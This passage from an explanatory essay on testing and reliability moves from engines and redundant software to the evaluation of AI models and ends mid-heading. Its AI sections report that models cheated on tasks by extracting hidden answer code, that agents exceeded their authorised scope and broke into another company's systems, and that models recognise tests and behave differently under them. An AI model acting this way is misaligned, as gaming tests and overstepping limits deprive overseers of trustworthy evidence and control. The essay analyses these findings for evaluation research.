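All these limits assume that the tests were a fair sample of use. Suppose instead that a share q of real use is of a kind that the tests never include. The probability of failure on a randomly chosen occasion of use is then

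p = (1 − q) × p_tested + q × p_untested

where p_tested is the failure probability under the kinds of conditions that the testers tried, and p_untested is the failure probability under the rest. More tests of the same kind give a lower bound on p_tested, but they have no effect on the second term.

Suppose, for illustration, that one use in 10,000 is of the untested kind (q = 0.0001) and that the system fails in a tenth of those uses (p_untested = 0.1). The second term is then 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000 uses.

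| Tests passed without a failure | 95% bound on p_tested | Resulting bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 |
| 3 million | 0.000001 | 0.000011 |
| 3 billion | 0.000000001 | 0.000010001 |

The first hundredfold increase in testing reduces the bound by a factor of ten. A further thousandfold increase reduces it by about 9%. Someone who looked only at the test record would claim a failure rate of one in a billion uses, when the true rate is at least one in 100,000.

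The gap comes from how the testers produced their tests, not from bad luck in sampling. Their method could never produce the missing kind of case, as with a simulator that has no volcanic ash or a test track where it never snows. If they had drawn 30,000 cases at random from real use, they would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing kind.

Testers who know nothing about the untested conditions can assume the worst and set p_untested to 1, so that p is at most p_tested + q. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar step for any reliability calculation, in which engineers estimate the probability that an assumption holds, called its coverage, and treat the system as failing whenever it does not. Under this worst-case assumption, a claim of one failure in a billion requires q to be below one in a billion. Showing that by observation would take about 3 billion records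 of actual use, none of which included unfamiliar conditions.

Records of conditions are at least easier to obtain than records of failures, because people can gather them without the new system. Weather services have measured gusts for decades, and the engine industry could estimate what share of birds weighed over 2.5 pounds from records of older engines. Nobody can use such records to estimate the share of conditions that differ from those tested in some respect nobody has recorded.

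An overlooked flaw can also affect every use instead of a small share. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that engineers have misunderstood how a metal ages, and that if they have, the part will fail once in 100,000 hours. The average rate over both possibilities is 0.001 × 0.00001, or one failure in 100 million hours. That is ten times the limit of one in a billion, even if the part is otherwise perfect. Despite this average, the fleet will probably have no such failures, but it will have many if the engineers are wrong.

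In work on conservative inference, Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao (2023) dropped the usual assumption that test results are statistically independent. They found that the assumption can make reliability estimates far too optimistic, because software that fails often in use may still be very likely to pass a whole series of related tests.

### Correcting for changed conditions

If testers know how use will differ from the tests, they can sometimes correct for the difference. The simplest method is to reweight the results, as with the hypothetical rifle that jams more often in humid air. Suppose testers fire 9,000 shots in dry air, with 9 jams, and 1,000 in humid air, with 10 jams. In the coming campaign, nine-tenths of the shots will be in humid air. Each test shot gets a weight:

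weight = share of use in that condition ÷ share of tests in that condition

The weight is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 for humid shots and 0.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.11 for dry ones. The weighted number of jams is 10 × 9 + 9 × 0.11 ≈ 91, or 0.0091 per shot, which is the rate expected in the campaign.

The method assumes "shared support", meaning that every condition that occurs in use also occurs in the tests. If the testers had fired no shots in humid air, the weight would be 0.9 ÷ 0, which is undefined. The method also assumes that, in humid air, rifles jam as often in the tests as in the campaign. That would be false if soldiers cleaned their rifles less often than testers did. Testers could reweight for cleaning too, but only if someone had thought of it as a relevant condition.

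Reweighting also reduces the effective number of tests, and the reduction grows as the conditions of use differ more from those of the tests. Here, nearly all of the estimate comes from the 1,000 humid shots. By a standard formula, the 10,000 weighted shots provide only about as much evidence as 1,200 shots fired under campaign conditions.

Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a more general result for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. It needs no weights and no shared support. In simplified notation, it is

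error in use ≤ error in the test + D + J

D is the largest difference that any two classifiers of the kind under study could show between how often they disagree with each other in the test and how often they do so in use. It is half the quantity called the divergence between the two sets of conditions. J, the joint error, is the lowest total of test error and use error that any single classifier of that kind could achieve.

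The proof is short. Let B be the classifier that achieves the total J.

1. Our classifier's error in use is at most B's error in use plus the frequency with which the two disagree in use.
2. They disagree in use at most D more often than they do in the test.
3. When they disagree in the test, at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree there at most as often as our test error plus B's test error.

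Adding these together gives the bound, because B's two errors sum to J. In an invented example, if the test error is 1%, D is 4% and J is 2%, the error in use is at most 7%.

| Term | What someone needs in order to estimate it | Whether test data alone can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the test | Test inputs with the right answers | Yes |
| D | Inputs from the test and from real use, without answers | No, because it needs a sample of real use |
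| J | Right answers for inputs from the test and from real use | No, because it needs answers from real use |

J is the hardest term to estimate before release. It becomes large when the correct answer for the same input differs between the test and use, and unlabelled recordings cannot reveal this, however many there are. If a hospital changes its definition of a disease, its scans look the same, so D is zero, but a classifier trained under the old definition will make new mistakes. People usually assume that J is small because they believe the task has not changed, which is a similarity judgement.

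The bound describes the worst case, so a classifier may do well in new conditions even when D is large. The bound is of little help for ultra-high reliability because its terms add up. A claim of one error in a billion would require both D and J to be below one in a billion, and a difference that affects so few inputs would probably not appear in a sample of a million recordings.

### Multiplying small probabilities

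By installing more than one of a part, engineers can also claim more reliability than they can test. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, traces this use of redundancy to John von Neumann, who in 1956 was trying to build dependable computers from undependable vacuum tubes. If one part has a 0.0001 probability of failing during some period, and a second identical part can do the same job, engineers calculate the probability that both fail as 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001. They need to test only the figure for a single part.

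Butler and Finelli work through the case of three programs that vote. Each program receives the same input, and the system acts on the answer that at least two of them give. It fails if two or more programs are wrong at once. If each fails on one run in a million, and the failures are independent, the system fails on about

3 × (0.000001)² = 3 × 10⁻¹² of its runs

because there are three possible pairs. At one run per second, testers could support the figure for a single program in about 35 days, using the rule of three. Testing the whole system's figure directly would take more than 30,000 years.

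The multiplication is valid only if one program's failure doesn't make the others more or less likely to fail. Without that assumption, the probability that Butler and Finelli's system fails during an hour could be anything from zero to about one in 100, compared with one in 100 million if the failures are independent.

Past incidents give many reasons to doubt that failures are independent. In 1982, a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, which restarted only after the plane had descended out of the cloud. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of a quadruple failure as an instrument fault. In 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded and the debris cut all three hydraulic systems. The geese over New York hit both engines of Flight 1549 within moments of each other.

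Redundant parts can also endanger one another. Downer imagines an aircraft that needs only one engine to fly. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster from an explosion or from losing every engine is about 2.8%. With four, it rises to 3.9% because more engines could explode.

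Engineers try to make failures more independent by using different designs for the same job. Downer argues that they must then judge which differences matter. Two circuits might use wires of different thickness, or one might use no wires, yet both might still depend on electricity. Deciding whether two designs are different therefore takes as much judgement as deciding whether they are similar, though only differences that affect when the parts fail are relevant.

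Even programs written by people who never communicate can fail together. Suppose, as in the invented figures used earlier, that one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that two such programs each fail on a tenth of the unfamiliar inputs and never on familiar ones. Each program then fails on one input in 100,000, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure on one input in 10 billion. But both programs receive the same input, and when it is unfamiliar they both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The true joint probability is therefore 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million, which is 10,000 times higher. Littlewood and Strigini give this as a general reason to expect joint failures, because one program's failure suggests that the input was difficult.

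Testing whether programs fail independently leads back to the original problem. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of finding no joint failure, and the testers might take that result as proof of independence.

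### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known experiment on independence used programs unreliable enough for joint failures to appear. In Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program, to the same specification, that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

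Every program was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 cases with two or more failures. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, which is too large to be due to chance.

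The shared mistakes were subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one student accounted for an angle of zero but forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Programs from different universities failed together, so a shared teacher does not explain the joint failures. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

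In the published counts, an average program failed on about 700 of the million cases. A majority vote among three programs chosen at random would have failed on about 37, if a vote fails whenever two of the three are wrong. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. Voting would therefore have been about 19 times better than using an average program, but more than 30 times worse than independence implies. The finding supports building redundant systems but undermines the usual calculation of their reliability. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, also conclude that using different designs can be expected to give some increase in reliability over a single version.

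Supporters of the technique disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The programmers were students, which Knight and Leveson had anticipated as a possible objection. They noted that the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program that shared several faults with others. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson accepted that their result might not extend to other applications. The result does show that separate authorship doesn't guarantee independent failures, so anyone who multiplies the programs' failure probabilities needs a further reason to assume independence.

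The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes how language models have renewed interest in the method by making extra programs cheap. This removes one of the old objections, but programs from a single model may contain the same mistakes, much as the students' programs did because the students shared misconceptions about angles. Developers can look for joint failures with a million random cases, as Knight and Leveson did. If they find none, the rule of three lets them claim a joint failure rate below three in a million.

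## Testing AI models before release

A count of failures is evidence only about the system that produced it, and with a language model it is easy to lose track of which system that was. AI companies train several versions of a model and run each one in a harness, which is the software, tools and instructions that connect it to its work. They also add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. A score also depends on which tasks the testers chose and how they marked the answers. Customers may use another version in another harness, with different safeguards, on tasks that nobody marks. Any of these differences can make test results a less reliable guide to how the model will behave in use, and measurements that testers published in 2026 show how large some of these effects are.

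### Two checkpoints with one name

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it, and one product name can cover several checkpoints. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in April 2026 on a checkpoint of a model from Anthropic. In one test, the model had to take over a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", through a 32-step attack. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to do this. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

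AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint completed the test in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial network that the earlier checkpoint had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts per checkpoint is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally good and finished nine of their twenty attempts on The Last Ones between them, chance alone would produce a split of six to three or wider about 37% of the time. The result on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. Smaller differences on The Last Ones are very weak evidence that one model is better than another. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave AISI's count for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as 2 in 10, and AISI's own report later that month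 gave 3 in 10.

Someone who read the April result and used "Claude Mythos Preview" in May may therefore have relied on a test of a different system. The lamp company that made its seals slightly cheaper each year had the same problem, but its product took years to diverge from the one tested.

### The same model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal, and is scored on how many actions it takes compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%.

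ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes that it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the history when it grew long. The foundation ran both at several levels of "reasoning effort", a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

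| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum adds 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one point in the other. A tester who learned the effect in one harness would therefore get it badly wrong in the other, whereas naval architects can calculate a correction for friction and apply it to any ordinary hull.

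OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games in that harness and 38.3% when they let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. They argued that tests should use these settings because OpenAI's products do. The company benefits from higher scores, but the argument is sound for anyone who wants to know how those products will perform. ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies, and a single plain harness is fairer for that. Regulators who test jet engines by firing birds into them also have to choose between a standard test and a realistic one.

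People who quote the scores often don't mention which harness produced them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison put Astra's 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web had also published this comparison.

A low score in a plain harness is weak reassurance that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a determined user could build a better harness. AISI limits each task in its main set of short cyber tests to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) to compare models over time, and it acknowledges that the resulting scores understate what the models can do. On the simulated networks it allowed 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that limit.

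### Safeguards on and off

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it could do if somebody got past them. A filter that blocked every question would hide this. The test therefore doesn't measure the combination of model and safeguards that customers use.

In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI based the test on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while Astra did so in none.

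If the safeguards work at all, 48% is an overestimate for the version of Sol that customers used, but the figure doesn't show by how much. Astra's 0% is hard to interpret without the number of cases. By the rule of three, a result of 0% in 100 independent cases would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 3%.

### Three ways to mark the same attempts

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long a human expert would take. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the model often cheated. By METR's definition, a model cheats if it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR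 detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness, and the time horizon depended on how it marked those attempts:

| How METR marked the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

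Counting attempts in which the model cheated as failures may make the figure too low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three resulting figures as a robust measurement.

The best rule for scoring a model's attempts to find a test's answer key depends on what someone wants to infer from the score. A company that needs working software gains nothing from the ability to find the key, because the company's own tasks have none. A security specialist might count the same attempts as evidence of skill.

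METR still had to judge how dangerous the model was. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks and would not fully automate AI research. METR based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not alter its conclusions.

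### Biology questions and laboratory work

Test tasks can leave out conditions that matter in use. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and do not penalize a model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. Failures can also mislead, as when the first checkpoint got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office systems, so the test did not show what it could do to the industrial ones.

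In biology, researchers have measured a gap between test tasks and practical ones. Governments and AI companies worry that a language model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus, and scores on written questions gave them some reason to. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The paper also cites an earlier result in which a leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about practical laboratory problems.

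Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to language models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts, without written protocols or technical instruction. Their five tasks, which together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

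The main result was that 5.2% of people with language models (4 of 77) completed the three central tasks, compared with 6.6% (5 of 76) without them. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

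This result does not show that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to complete the central tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result still makes a very large effect unlikely, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model that outscores virologists on a written test can turn a novice into a virologist.

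The two studies used overlapping sets of models, so differences between versions probably explain little of the contrast. But the users had different tasks. Someone answering a written question can copy a model's reply, whereas someone in a laboratory has to recognise a bad reply, ask a better question and carry out the procedure by hand. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that people learn some of these skills best by watching. Zhang and colleagues found a related weakness even on written problems, where the models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. Each study may be sound on its own, but *When benchmark inferences do not compose* warns that combining sound steps can still lead to an unsound conclusion.

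### Why the trial does not settle the matter for later models

How far the result applies to newer models depends on why the novices failed. A better model could change the outcome if the advice was bad, but improved written advice would not help much if the novices lacked manual skill.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA task. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with language models who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 succeeded, which pointed to a lack of manual skill. However, many had ordered several pieces of DNA, some right and some wrong. Their notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used an unsuitable method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked. The success rate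 at the practical stage was therefore as high as 41% (12 in 29), rather than 21% (12 in 56).

The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. This comparison of mechanisms, like the one Daniel Steel recommends for animal studies, identifies the step where the novices failed and checks whether newer models differ there. It is good evidence that the 2025 result could change, but it doesn't show by how much. The 29 people with a workable plan may have been the most capable, in which case correct advice would help the others less than the 41% suggests. The reanalysis also didn't repeat the laboratory work.

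Since the trial, people have had more practice with language models, and developers have built models specifically for biology. Both changes would tend to increase the effect. But the effect could be smaller in real misuse, because Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) and supplied a laboratory and materials that a novice would otherwise have to find. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do.

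Test designers have also tried to write more realistic tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that require a model to interpret raw data from routine experiments. Earlier tests used charts and images that scientists had selected for publication, which are less ambiguous than most laboratory results. The new tasks are closer to laboratory work in this respect, but they still do not involve a novice.

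### Eight assumptions about the thing under test

A model that answers one question and then forgets it is at least the same system when the next question arrives. AI companies now also sell agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, operate other software and sometimes keep a memory. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, asked how well established testing methods work for agents that help commanders to plan and direct operations. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and worked out what each practice takes for granted. This gave them eight assumptions, and they argue that agents weaken every one. A jet engine makes a useful comparison, because nobody expects it to learn:

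| Assumption | A jet engine | An agent with tools and a memory |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can describe the relevant behaviour in advance and sort it into classes | Largely true | It devises new plans, and two plans of the same apparent type can have very different effects |
| Testers can specify the inputs | Partly true, since the list of birds and weather may omit something | It decides what to look up, so some inputs are unknown until it runs |
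| Its connections to other systems are fixed before use | True | It may gain new tools, databases or partner agents after the test |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Roughly true, apart from wear | A small early difference affects every later step, and memory links one trial to the next |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Roughly true, if inspectors monitor wear and the factory keeps to the design | Its memory can change its behaviour while the version number stays the same |
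| The objective stays the same | True | It may change its priorities as the situation develops |
| Parts behave in the whole system as they did alone | Partly true, since debris from one part can disable others | Agents send one another free text that nobody specified beforehand |
| A person can understand the system and intervene in time | Partly true, since a crew may have only seconds | It may produce decisions faster than anyone can check them |

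Memory and tools most weaken the assumptions that a fixed machine meets best, which are those about connections, objectives and stability over time. The other assumptions were never quite true of machines, as the goose strike over New York and the DC-10's severed hydraulic systems showed.

Two of the military examples show how an agent can pass a competent test and still surprise its users. In the first, a system that recommends moves for military units proposes transferring a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes reassigning the unit that protects the main force, an hour before the main force goes into action. A tester who sorts behaviour into classes would put both proposals under "reassign one unit" and might examine only the harmless one. In the second, a system maintains a picture of nearby ships from one watch to the next. The officer who takes over inherits the system's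 guesses along with its observations and cannot tell them apart. No rule requires a new test, because the software has not changed.

The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent, so a thousand successes by an agent that remembers its earlier trials may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones. In long tasks, small chances of departing from the usual path add up. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of doing so at each step, it will complete 50 steps without a departure only 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of the time. Most departures may be harmless, but testers need enough runs to learn the range of outcomes, since no single run is typical.

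Developers can restore some of the assumptions by erasing the agent's memory before each task and keeping its list of tools fixed, which makes old test results a better guide to later behaviour. But the system watching the ships would then forget them at every change of watch. Richard and colleagues think that testers can still support narrower claims, such as claims about one role in a defined mission, and that some of the evidence has to come from use after deployment.

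They inferred how much agents strain each assumption from what agents are like, and ran no experiments to measure it. They also relied on public documents, so they may have missed solutions that armed forces keep secret. The list is therefore more useful as a set of questions to ask about a particular agent than as proof that testing agents is futile.

### When the system can recognise a test

Language models have acquired an ability to detect when they are being tested, without anyone programming it in directly. An engine cannot react to being on a test stand, and Volkswagen had to program its diesel cars to recognise one. Researchers call the models' ability evaluation awareness, a term that does not imply consciousness. It means that being tested is itself a factor that might affect a model's behaviour, and an unusual one because it always differs between testing and real use.

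Joe Needham and colleagues made an early measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge which were tests. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. The models could often tell the difference when asked, but the study doesn't show how often they considered the question unprompted, or whether the answer affected what they did.

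The OpenAI study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in actual use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the test measured whether a model respects warnings, and that the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. They also wrote this, falsely, in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

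All six models respected warnings less often in the test than at work, the opposite of the usual fear that a model will behave well in a test and badly afterwards. The reason seems to be what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they took it for a test of resistance to malicious planted instructions. Presumably that belief gave them a reason to ignore the warning.

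Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment to separate the two kinds of awareness. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it the test's purpose changed the rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the other when it was wrong. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of guesses, because the researchers chose what to tell the agent. However, the test cases only roughly matched the real ones, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap.

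These rates are based only on what a model writes. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention the possibility but give it no weight. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its methods for measuring this are imperfect.

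If awareness does affect behaviour, its effect on a test result can be large. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 2% of the cases where it believes it is in a test and in 10% of the others. Suppose also that it believes this in 70% of test cases and 15% of real ones, which are plausible figures given OpenAI's rates. The rate of misbehaviour is then

in the test: 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%

in use: 0.15 × 2% + 0.85 × 10% = 8.8%

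The model does twice as badly in use as the test suggests. Testers could correct for this by reweighting the results, as with the rifles in humid air, but only if they knew what the model believed in each case. The test would instead make OpenAI's models look worse than they are.

Models from other companies may react differently. In November 2026, peralice, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, tested two Anthropic models in an environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, and in 7% when the prompt stated that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous model, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. Announcing a test changed little in the OpenAI experiment, but peralice's sentence also hinted at the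 purpose of the test, so both results fit the view that purpose matters most.

The post describes a couple of days' work on one environment, and its author calls the findings very tentative. It also reports that Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the environments that peralice's group had built to tempt it, but took shortcuts in an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. This result bears more directly on predicting behaviour in new conditions, though one task is weak evidence. It is what we would expect if a model had learned to recognise planted temptations without becoming more honest.

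Models from Chinese companies, like those from American ones, can detect when they are being tested. Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). Infobae reports that OpenAI has observed the ability growing with each generation of models, so a new model may recognize a test that its predecessor could not distinguish from real use, even if the test is unchanged.

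METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring, because a company that detects and reports open misbehaviour would probably notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, since the model might have learned to escape detection. A clean record would fit both an honest model and a deceptive one, just as the emeralds observed so far in Goodman's example are both green and grue.

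METR names kinds of evidence besides behaviour in tests, such as how the company trained the model and what its monitoring of internal use has found. This evidence should differ between an honest model and a deceptive one, so it could provide reassurance that tests alone cannot. METR adds that outsiders cannot check it in an ordinary evaluation before release, because they would need deep access to the company's systems.

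The most direct check is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. Hsu and Arnesen could do this only because people were already using the six models. Before release, the developer of a new model has no records of real use and has to assume that the gap between test and real behaviour will resemble those of earlier models. Among the six, the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

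## Evaluation while a system is in use

Once a system is in use, its operators can collect records of real use, which may include conditions that no tester thought of. In the Gulf War of 1991, the US Army used Patriot, a missile originally designed to shoot down aircraft, against Iraq's Scud missiles. According to a 1992 report by the US General Accounting Office, Patriot's computer made a tiny error in measuring time, and the error grew while the system stayed on. The designers had expected crews to run a Patriot battery for a few hours and then move it, but in the Gulf some crews left theirs running for days. On 25 February, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been on for more than 100 hours when it searched the wrong part of the sky for an incoming Scud. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

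The fault had already shown up in use. Two weeks before the attack, Israel had reported that its Patriots became less accurate after running for eight hours. The Army corrected the software, but officials assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for that long, and the correction reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

Anyone who relies on records of use therefore also has to judge that future conditions will be like those on record, that the monitored cases are like the rest, and that the system has not changed since. The Army had the right record but wrongly judged that Israel's crews were unusual.

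### Why airliners are about as reliable as predicted

Civil aviation has the best records of use. Airliners crash about as rarely as regulators' calculations predict, and unreliable machinery causes few of the crashes. Downer cites a 1998 estimate that someone who took a random flight every day would need 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash. Yet no feasible test could confirm that each of an airliner's critical systems fails less than once in a billion hours, so the regulators' predictions ought to be untrustworthy. Downer calls this mismatch between weak methods and accurate predictions the aviation paradox.

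His explanation is that regulators rely less on tests and calculations than their paperwork suggests. In practice, they look at how earlier airliners performed, satisfy themselves that the proposed changes will not make matters worse, and assume the new aircraft will be about as reliable as the old ones, much as armies do with rifles.

This works only if new airliners closely resemble old ones. Downer uses the term "design stability" for the industry's deep reluctance to adopt a new design or material until others have tried it thoroughly. Fly-by-wire controls, which carry the pilot's commands as electrical signals, and lightweight composite materials both promised large fuel savings, but manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used them for decades.

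Airliners have also become safer through what Edward Constant called "recursive practice". Investigators study each failure, sometimes searching the ocean floor for years, and designers use what the investigators learn. Boeing collects these lessons in a volume that its engineers consult when they plan a new airliner. Many are very specific, such as how metal cracks between certain rivets in damp, salty air, which is useful only while designers keep using those rivets. Keeping designs stable therefore keeps old lessons useful, as well as old statistics. A regulator who only wants to predict a failure rate doesn't need the lessons, since a stable design's record predicts its failure rate whether that record is good or poor.

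One difficulty for this account is deciding how much a design can change and still count as "stable". Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many aviation engineers regarded the move to composites as a radical innovation. Downer replies that this shows how conservative the industry's idea of innovation is. His reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the change can always be called small if the new airliner proves safe and large if it doesn't. A firmer test would require researchers to classify the changes before they knew the results.

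The service record also confirms less than it may seem to. Suppose that an airliner type has flown 100 million hours and has 100 critical systems, each of which fails catastrophically once in a billion hours. The expected number of such failures is

100 million hours × 100 systems ÷ 1 billion hours = 10

If investigators count about ten failures, the systems are on average as reliable as the regulator required. But if one system has had no failures in 100 million hours, the rule of three implies only that its failure rate is probably below one in 33 million hours. One bad system could go unnoticed among 99 good ones for years. The record is therefore much better evidence about airliners as a whole than about any one part, and it is weak evidence about a newly added part.

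In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer calls rigorous analysis and oversight vital, but thinks they stop helping long before reliability reaches the level airliners need. He points to military aircraft, which are far less reliable than airliners although their makers also test them. The comparison fits his explanation but does not prove it, because air forces accept more danger in exchange for performance.

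### Concorde and nuclear reactors

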